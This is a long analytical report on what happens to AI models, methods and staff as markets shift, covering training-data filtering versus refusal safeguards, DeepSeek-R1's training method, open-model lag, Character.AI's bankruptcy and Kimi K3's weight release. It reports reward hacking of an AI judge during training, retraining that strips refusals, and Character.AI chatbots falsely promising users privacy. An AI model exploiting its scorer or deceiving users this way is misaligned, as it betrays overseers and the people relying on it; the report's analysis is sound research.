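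If a developer filters documents containing dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the model never acquires much of that knowledge, and an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker just has to change its behaviour. In 2025 the Institute and its partners, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as safeguards added after training, without making the model significantly worse at other tasks.

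Casper and colleagues, reviewing studies up to early 2026, conclude that filtering gives durable protection when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does little against toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, probably because a model needs few examples to learn such behavior. It also failed for some narrow scientific topics and was ineffective in one attempt with gpt-oss. Nobody knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

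Computing power is a smaller obstacle. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. It is harder to tell whether a model could work out dangerous information from the documents that remain.

Enough data and training can overcome any of these safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that difficult. If a funding collapse cut chip rents by about 70%, as in the fire sale described earlier, the computing needed to retrain a filtered model would also cost about 70% less, but cheaper chips wouldn't supply the specialist data or the skill to use it. A safeguard that depends on scarce knowledge should therefore last longer than one that depends on the price of computing.

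The Institute recommends that auditors with full access to a model try to retrain it for harmful purposes before its developer publishes the weights. It also suggests releasing models in stages, starting with hosted access so that the developer can watch how people use them. A developer who finds a serious problem during that first stage can still withdraw that version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

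## DeepSeek-R1: what a published method makes possible

A published method is even harder to withdraw than a released model. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and a paper describing how it trained the model. OpenAI had offered similar models since September 2024 but had not published its method. Within eight weeks of R1's release, other teams had reproduced parts of the training, and some had used similar ideas to improve models that were already public.

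### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with a 671-billion-weight base model, which had only learned to predict text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, gets a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gave the model questions whose answers a simple program could check, without showing it how to reason. For a maths problem, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with additional points for using the required format.

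The model tried each question 16 times, and the training program scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward, ignoring the points for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Later, when the model gets 12 of 16 right, each correct attempt scores only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions have a large effect, as do rare mistakes on easy ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

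This technique is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The older alternative, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards, which takes a lot of extra memory.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1 itself, DeepSeek added some readable examples at the start, a round of training on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

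DeepSeek also trained smaller open models to imitate R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. A 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained this way reached 72.6% on the AIME, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached only 47%. Training on R1's answers worked much better for the smaller model than reinforcement learning did, so the paper was far more useful to people who also had R1.

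### Reproductions within eight weeks

*DAPO* (2025), a reproduction by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, came out on March 17. They first trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on the AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, and other teams had had similar trouble. With several changes, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

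When the changes were added one by one, the largest gain, eight points, came from skipping questions that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Another six points came from no longer penalising answers just for running out of space. Another change loosened a limit on how much one update can alter the model. Under the usual setting, a word with a 1% probability could rise to only 1.2%, which made it hard for the model to adopt unusual approaches.

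*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used PPO instead of GRPO on the same base model and beat DeepSeek's result in a tenth of the training steps. GRPO's group-relative scoring was therefore convenient but not essential. DeepSeek's most valuable disclosure was probably that reinforcement learning with checkable answers works on a large scale. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this approach to base models from several developers, including Meta's Llama and Mistral, with only about 8,000 maths examples. The gains carried over to tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

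Other teams trained their own models on R1's outputs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the datasets these teams built, mostly from R1's solutions to maths and programming problems. The table shows what different teams achieved with 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

| Team and method | Training examples or problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, imitation of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
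| AM, imitation of R1 | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1, imitation of R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO, imitation of human experts and several models | 817 | 57.1% |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua, reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50% |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model with a tenth of the examples. None of these models matched R1, although AM reached 76.5% with a 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5. These scores may also overstate the models' ability. The 2024 competition took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the base models may have been trained on the competition problems. On the 2025 competition, Light-R1 scored 64.3% and LIMO 44.5%. That competition may have been harder, but most of the teams didn't report removing test questions from their training data.

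R1 itself may have mattered less than its method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. Those later models are reasoning models, like R1.

### Better reasoning from 1,000 examples

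Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. In *s1* (January 31, 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed that very little additional training could make it much better. They fine-tuned its 32-billion-weight version on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition maths.

They also made the model reason for longer by automatically adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30, without changing its weights.

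The first solutions came from Google's Gemini, so s1 began as an attempt to match OpenAI's models, not as a copy of R1. Eleven days later the team released s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the team had replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's for this version. Epoch AI collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The original Qwen2.5 scored 47%, s1 59.6% and s1.1 63.6%. OpenAI's full o1 model, released in December 2024, was still well ahead at 75%.

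The training itself must have been very cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the examples were about 6,000 tokens each, like DeepSeek's maths examples, five passes through all 1,000 would take about 6 × 10^18 operations. One H100 could do that in around four hours, which would cost about $10 at March 2026 rental prices. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10^24 operations, over 250,000 times as many, to train a Qwen2.5 model less than half the size. Muennighoff and colleagues needed skilled people to pick 1,000 good questions out of 59,000, but anyone can now download the result.

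### Why a test on release day can't settle later risk

Six million tokens are far too few to teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the weights and that the examples brought it out. DeepSeek's paper also attributes much of R1's potential to the base model. If so, tests of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 measured what people could get out of it with the methods of the time, and five months later they could get considerably more out of the same weights.

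The developer of a hosted model can decide whether to apply a new method to it, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can apply the method themselves. A new paper can therefore make thousands of existing copies more capable. Auditors can retrain a model with every known method before its release, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. They can't try methods that nobody has invented, so the risk they measure is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

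This matters less if developers keep releasing better open models. By the time people could improve Qwen2.5 with R1's reasoning, they could also download R1, so the improved Qwen2.5 added little to what a malicious user could already do, except on hardware too small for R1. Old weights would matter more if a funding collapse made new releases rare but researchers kept publishing methods that improved existing models.

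### Which models and tasks benefit

The gains depend on the base model. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on the same 800,000 examples, the one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%. R1's base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. A weak model from 2022 might have little latent ability to bring out.

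Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. For writing and general helpfulness, another model has to judge the answers, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek used such judgments only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports the same problem in an 8-billion-weight model trained only on general questions. The model's answers became abnormally long and it began to exploit the scoring, so training was stopped after about 150 steps. Mixing in tasks with checkable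 answers reduced the problem.

Some dangerous abilities are easier to train this way than others. The method suits hacking well because a program can quickly check whether an attack on a piece of software works, but checking a biological protocol takes days or weeks in a laboratory. Training on maths also can't teach a model facts that a developer filtered out of the training data.

### What the paper left out

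The first attempt in *DAPO* scored 17 points below DeepSeek's own result, which gives a rough idea of how much worse results can be when a team has only the published description of a method. Zhang, Deng and colleagues list the training data and many of the settings among the things DeepSeek had not released. Without a full account of failed experiments, other teams also have to repeat some of them.

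DeepSeek's later, expanded version of the paper shows how much a single setting can matter. In its first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set the limit on each update to 10, when most people used 0.2. The ByteDance team had independently found that 0.2 was too strict, but raised the upper limit only to 0.28. DeepSeek also reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when it was at 1, the value *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used. A team that tried only the usual value might have given up on PPO.

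Departing staff take some of this knowledge with them. The expanded paper marks at least five of its authors as no longer on DeepSeek's team. They presumably remember which experiments failed, as ICOT's researchers remembered parallel programming methods they had never fully written down.

It is harder to establish whether the leading laboratories publish less than they used to. OpenAI didn't share o1's method, and *DAPO* says the central recipe is kept out of technical reports on reasoning models in general. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Estimates for new models may just take time, though Epoch AI already had one for the open model Kimi K2.5, released in January. DeepSeek, by contrast, published more about R1 than it had at first. These cases suggest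 that developers of closed models have become more secretive, but they are too few to show how much changed between 2025 and 2026.

Secrecy about o1 gave OpenAI about a four-month lead before DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results. DeepSeek could do this because it had the chips and staff. After a funding collapse, fewer teams could afford to rediscover an unpublished method, and it might survive only in private files and the memories of people who had moved to other jobs.

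### How far open models trail closed ones

In recent measurements, open models mostly reached an ability similar to that of closed models three to seven months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the first of the two hacking lags in the table, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists all the other lags.

| What the models did | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Many tests combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
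| Many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests combined (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Many tests, only models that fit on one gaming chip | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The four-month figure is close to the four and a half months estimated from OpenRouter's data, but the method behind it favors open models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale since the first reasoning models, so the average gap of 8 points corresponds to nearly seven months.

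The lag may be longer than even six or seven months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. In hacking, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI nevertheless found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since its 2025 tests, when it was between 6 and 10 months.

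Models that fit on home computers take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025, a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, although Epoch AI warned that the lag in everyday use might be longer. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that one such chip would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, so his prediction implies a lag of nearly two years. Osman called the forecast conservative.

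Better methods account for much of this progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and that better algorithms alone made models about three times as efficient each year. After two years of that threefold gain, a task would cost a ninth as much on the same chips at the same rent. A collapse in investment would slow the search for better algorithms, but people could still use those already published.

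How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on which developers run out of money first. Interconnects predicts that Chinese developers of open models will have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and that the effect on their models will be visible three to nine months later. If closed developers could still raise money then, the lag would grow. If they couldn't, their former employees might publish some of what they knew, and anyone with an open model could try it.

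## Character.AI: who gets the model, the data and the staff when a company fails

Many AI companies keep their best models private, so if one fails, its creditors can sell the weights like any other property. Character.AI, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. By early December it had found buyers for its models and most of its users' conversations. Its founders had left for Google two years earlier.

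### From a $1 billion valuation to an auction

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2023 investors put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

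In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) calls a "hackquisition". Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*), but it didn't buy the company, which kept its app and its users.

Those users brought in little money, and families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to self-harm and suicide. It settled several of the cases in early 2026. In 2025 it had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. When it filed for bankruptcy, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy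 auction* (2026). That is about 70 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. Koebler reports that the company blamed legal costs for part of its troubles but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision. Section 363 lets the company sell assets free of most old debts and claims. Character.AI chose two opening bidders, called stalking horses, whose offers others had to beat. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for nearly everything else and was due a $350,000 fee if it lost.

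Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder when that company was one day old, and asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Together, the two bids equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation, and the cash from Smirks and Pangs would cover less than three months of the company's losses.

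The court had not approved either sale as of December 5, 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hold a hearing on them on December 7 and 8. If the judge approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around December 31, according to its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs drops out.

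### What the buyers would get

| Asset | Where it goes if the court approves |
|---|---|
| Right to use some of the technology | Google has had a licence since 2024, and Disney would get a permanent one |
| Models and their weights | Smirks and Pangs |
| App, website and brand | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs |
| Under-18s' accounts and chats | Nobody. The sale leaves them out |
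| Contracts for servers and other AI infrastructure | Smirks and Pangs takes over 58 |
| Founders, last long-serving chief executive and many engineers | Already at Google or Disney |

A November court filing also listed nine patents, advertising data and the accounts through which the company earns advertising revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). It didn't list AI chips among the main assets. Character.AI seems to have rented most of its computing power, so its failure would put few cheap chips on the market.

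Disney's licence is non-exclusive, so the company could license some technology to Disney and still sell the technology itself to Smirks and Pangs, which no owner could do with a server. But each licence may also give another company copies of the code or weights, which makes them harder to control later.

The auction winner could run the models, store them unused, delete them or publish them. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service going. It has little reason to publish weights it has just paid for, because a competitor could then run the same characters without buying them.

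The $32 million price covers the brand and a large group of regular users as well as the models, so it is impossible to tell how much of it is for the models. Old models probably keep more of their value in this business than in programming, since OpenRouter's role-play customers switched models much more slowly than its programmers did. Users of a companion app would also lose their chat history if they moved to a better model elsewhere.

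Other AI start-ups would have less to sell. Some have only fine-tuned another company's model, and their rights to it depend on a contract. Others pay to send requests to a hosted model and have no weights. If such a company fails, its creditors get an app, some data and perhaps a few files from fine-tuning, while the base model stays with its developer.

### Private chats as property

Character.AI's most sensitive asset is its users' conversations. The company holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and many of the chats are about mental health, sex or family problems. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the data offered for sale also included internet addresses, information related to users' locations and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users.

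Character.AI's chatbots had told people that nobody else would see what they shared. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, which represents nearly 250 consumer groups, tested the service and sent the judge some of the replies. One chatbot promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's written privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the company to sell at least some chats, as *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports.

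American law already has a procedure for selling a failed company's customer data, partly because of the dot-com crash. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' details but tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued, and many states objected to the sale. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary that had owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed. Congress changed the bankruptcy code in 2005. If a sale of personal data would break a company's privacy policy, the court now has to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and consider the harm to customers before approving the sale.

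In October 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI's platform and data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract, filed on November 5, included none of these conditions and offered the assets "as is". Later that month the attorneys general of 41 states and the District filed an objection. They argued that state law barred the sale of minors' chats and other sensitive conversations, and that a buyer would have to follow state rules on companion chatbots. Duncan (2026) points out in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the proposed terms wouldn't have required the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data.

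The objections have had some effect. The court appointed an ombudsman, whose review also covers the sale of AI-related assets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On December 2 the company announced that under-18s' accounts and the associated data would not go to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied selling data to a data buyer, saying that adults' chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. Excluding the minors' data from the sale doesn't delete it, so somebody still has to erase the files or pay to keep them safe after the company has sold nearly everything else.

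If the judge forbade any sale of the chats, the company could destroy them, and as far as anyone knows no other full set would exist. The court's decision would be effective because the chats had been kept secret, unlike the LAION dataset, which thousands of people could have copied before its creators withdrew it.

### Orders to delete a model

Deleting the chats would not delete the models trained on them. In the consumer federation's letter to the judge, Ben Winters wrote that users' chats are built into the company's language models. He also pointed to a precedent for "algorithmic disgorgement", in which a regulator makes a company delete a model trained on data the company had no right to use. He did not ask the judge for any particular order in the letter.

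The FTC has imposed such orders since 2019, mostly in settlements. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that it misled customers about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In 2021 Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and any face recognition models it developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on data that its diet app collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023 over its use of face recognition on shoppers.

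If the company only had to delete the data, it could keep the benefit of having used it. The model is better at recognising faces because it was trained on a customer's photos, even though they may add little to the finished model's file. Removing just that contribution is usually very difficult, so the FTC requires the company to delete the whole model. A company that complies with the order and wants a replacement has to train a new model on data it is allowed to use.

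Such an order has to cover the right models and every copy of them. The company first has to work out which versions were trained on the forbidden data, which it can do only if it kept good training records. It then has to search its servers, its backups and any contractors' machines. Licensees may have copies too, and a former employee might have taken one. The regulator can punish a company that lies about having finished but has no direct way to count the copies.

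For Character.AI that search would still be manageable. The likely places are the company's rented servers and backups, and anything Google received in 2024. After the sale, Smirks and Pangs would have the weights, and Disney might have some of them. A regulator who wanted a model deleted would therefore do better to act before the sale closes, or at least to make the order binding on the buyers. If Character.AI had published the weights, a regulator could order the company and the main hosting sites to delete them, but the copies on people's own machines would remain, as they did when Meta tried to withdraw LLaMA.

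Bankruptcy can also leave nobody to carry out a regulator's order. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used personal data from Facebook, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. The FTC ordered it in 2019 to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but by then the company had stopped operating and had not responded to the FTC's complaint.

Excluding minors' data from the Character.AI sale has the same weakness as cleaning LAION's dataset. If the company trained its models on chats with under-18s, Smirks and Pangs will get models shaped partly by those chats, though not the chats themselves. Nobody has shown how much of any particular conversation the models retain.

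### The staff left before the auction

A bankrupt company can't auction its employees, so anyone who wants them has to hire them. Disney announced on September 18, 2026 that Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, would become Disney's first chief technology officer, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission. Anand started on October 2, ten days before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and Siegler reports that Anand brought much of his technical team with him.

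A transition services agreement between Character.AI and Disney is dated the day of the announcement, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had probably planned the hiring and the licence together, because engineers who know a system are much more useful to a new employer that has the right to use it. Disney didn't need to take on the app or its legal problems to get both.

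Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024, about 50 times as much as the two winning bids of 2026 combined. The difference is only a rough measure of what the founders were worth, because Google's payment also covered a licence to technology that was then fairly new, and by 2026 Character.AI had been through two years of lawsuits while its rivals' models improved. But Google could have trained a chatbot without the licence, and it probably wouldn't have paid so much if Shazeer had stayed at Character.AI.

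### Dot-com workers whose skills aged

People who expect a crash to leave something useful often point to trained workers, as Doctorow did with the students who learned programming during the dot-com boom. The economists Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray tested a version of this idea in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*. They used French administrative records that link workers to employers to follow skilled people who took their first jobs in information and communications technology during the boom of the late 1990s.

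The comparison group was similar skilled workers who entered the labour market at the same time but started in other sectors. Both groups faced the same economy, so a general recession can't explain a difference between them. The technology workers started on wages about 5% higher, but their pay grew more slowly, and after fifteen years they earned about 6% less than the comparison group.

If the difference changed at a steady rate, the technology workers fell behind after about seven years. Over the full fifteen years, the two groups would have earned nearly the same total, and most of the cost would come later in the technology workers' careers.

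Hombert and Matray concluded that these workers earned less because their skills had aged. People who join a young technology learn its early tools, which may soon be replaced, while people who start in a slower-moving field can use what they learned in their first job for much longer. The boom could also have drawn in weaker workers, who would have earned less anywhere, but Hombert and Matray found that the spread of wages within each group didn't fit that explanation.

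Some AI skills have already lost value. In 2023 many engineers learned to split long documents into pieces because most models could read only a few thousand words at a time, but later models accept whole books. The ability to judge whether a model's answers are reliable, or to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, should stay useful for longer.

The French study shows that working in a boom doesn't guarantee lasting expertise, even in a sector that kept growing after the crash, but it doesn't show that the boom's training was wasted. A person who earns 6% less than a comparable colleague can still be highly skilled, and wages don't measure benefits to others, such as free software the person writes. The study also compared technology workers with other skilled workers, whereas Doctorow was thinking partly of people who would otherwise have had little technical training.

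### Teams that took their knowledge with them

Stable Diffusion stayed in use through Stability AI's crisis, but Robin Rombach and several of the model's other creators left the company in early 2024. In August they announced a new company, Black Forest Labs, with $31 million from investors. The same day, they released FLUX.1, a family of image models, some with open weights. Within a few months, they had built a strong competitor to Stability AI's models.

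They didn't need Stability AI's files to do it. Some of their methods were in published papers, but much of what they knew was probably harder to write down, such as which training images to leave out or what to try when a run goes wrong. The team had worked together since before Stable Diffusion, so each member also knew what the others could do. Much of this knowledge would have been less useful if they had gone to five different companies.

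Black Forest Labs is a favourable example, because its founders were famous and investors were eager to pay for AI teams in 2024. That March, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the chatbot start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Such examples leave out people who left failed start-ups and never worked in AI again. The French records include people whose careers went badly, so they are a better guide to what happens to an ordinary worker.

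Both kinds of evidence fit the idea that expertise stays current when people keep working in the field. The Stability AI researchers went on training image models without a break, so their knowledge did not go out of date. A researcher who spends five years on ordinary business software will remember the principles but will have missed five years of new methods, many of which work only at a scale too large to practise on a laptop.

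Practice therefore depends on access to computing power, which a funding collapse could make easier for small groups. Renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $1.7 million at March 2026 prices, but about $530,000 at the $0.73 an hour estimated earlier for chips resold in a fire sale. A university or small company might be able to afford the lower price. Its researchers could then keep training medium-sized models, though they would lose practice at the largest runs.

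Somebody also has to employ the researchers, preferably as a team. Japan's computer companies and universities took in most of the Fifth Generation project's researchers. Without such an employer, a team breaks up as its members take whatever jobs they can find, and their shared knowledge is hard to rebuild even if they are all still working.

### One bankruptcy among well-funded rivals

Character.AI failed while investors were still putting large sums into AI. The price at auction rose to more than three times the opening bid, a second bidder was ready to take the platform, and Disney and Google could afford to hire its staff. Its particular problems, including the lawsuits and a young audience it had to turn away, also make it a poor guide to how a company that sells programming tools would fail.

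In a general collapse, many companies would put models and teams up for sale in the same months. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1992 that the people who can make the best use of a specialised asset are usually in the same industry as its owner, so they are likely to be short of money at the same time. The assets then sell cheaply to outsiders who can do less with them, or don't sell at all. Disney, which isn't an AI company, might still be able to bid, but it wouldn't need many chatbot teams.

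A model without a buyer could easily disappear, even though storing a terabyte of weights in the cloud costs only roughly $300 a year. A bankrupt company may stop paying all its bills at once, and the storage provider eventually deletes the account. If the weights were private and nobody had saved them elsewhere, the model would be permanently lost.

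## Kimi K3: releasing weights under market pressure

Character.AI could put its models up for auction because it had kept the weights private. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, gave up that control over its best model in July 2026. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that by July 20 Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Reuters reported at the time that the company was also pursuing a public share offering. On July 27 Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion weights, making K3 the largest open model so far.

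### Eleven days from launch to download

Moonshot could probably have sold K3 as a closed model. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line work, against 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 trailed Fable 5 by more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, scoring 43.5% to Fable 5's 53.3%. In a July commentary, 王 notes that Moonshot admitted a clear gap between K3 and those two models in everyday use.

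But K3 also had open competitors. DeepSeek had published a preview of its V4 model in April, and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published GLM-5.2 in June. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for the larger version of V4, while Moonshot charged $15 for K3. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of American models. Customers who wanted a cheaper model, or one they could run themselves, already had good choices, so a closed K3 would have had to win them over on quality alone.

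Moonshot had already promised to release K3's weights when computing capacity ran short in July, so that shortage did not cause the release. The company had published the weights of an earlier model, K2, a year before. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a guide to the newly launched model, listed its weights as "coming soon". Moonshot then set a deadline of July 27, according to vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models. A longer-lasting shortage may still have influenced the original decision.

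The eleven days of hosted access could have been the first step in the kind of staged release that the UK AI Security Institute recommends, but Moonshot had fixed the date for releasing the weights in advance. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) displayed a countdown to that date and offered to email people when the weights were public. Calling off the release would have been embarrassing, particularly for a company hoping to sell shares. The model card lists dozens of scores for reasoning, programming, office work and vision. Apart from some security tasks in Moonshot's own programming test, it lists no tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

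### What Moonshot gained from other companies' servers

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights let Moonshot "unlock all that extra compute capacity" other companies had built. Chan also thinks wide adoption can give a developer influence even when it can't serve every user itself. Moonshot didn't respond to Krywko's request for comment, so Chan's explanation of its motives is an outsider's.

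Releasing K3's weights makes economic sense while Moonshot lacks the chips to serve every subscriber. If someone it turns away uses K3 through another host, Moonshot loses no revenue and gains a user who knows its model. Once Moonshot has chips to spare, that host becomes a competitor. Giving away weights therefore costs a developer least when it is short of chips, as Chinese developers have been since the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. A funding collapse that made chips plentiful would weaken this reason to release weights, at least for developers who could legally buy the chips.

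Moonshot also kept some control over the largest hosts. Under a licence clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. K2's licence had only required large commercial users to display the model's name.

Willison wrote on the day of K3's release that seven hosts were already selling it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Developers of older open models had typically charged far more than the cheapest host. The hosts may be matching Moonshot's price because they owe it a share of their K3 revenue, or because the hardware is too expensive for them to charge less. At least one host, Umans, served the model from the first day without a partnership, according to its *Kimi K3 from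 day zero*.

If Moonshot went bankrupt, its rights in K3 would probably pass to whoever bought its assets, and the new owner could ask large hosts for more money or refuse to renew their licence agreements. A large American cloud company might then have the files, the chips and the customers but no legal right to sell the service. Small hosts and people running K3 for themselves would be in a better position.

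There is good evidence that K3 spread quickly. 王 reports that it received more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face within half an hour, and that Hugging Face's chief executive called it the fastest-growing release in the site's history. But liking a model takes little effort, and Moonshot's reputation had already drawn more subscribers than the company could serve.

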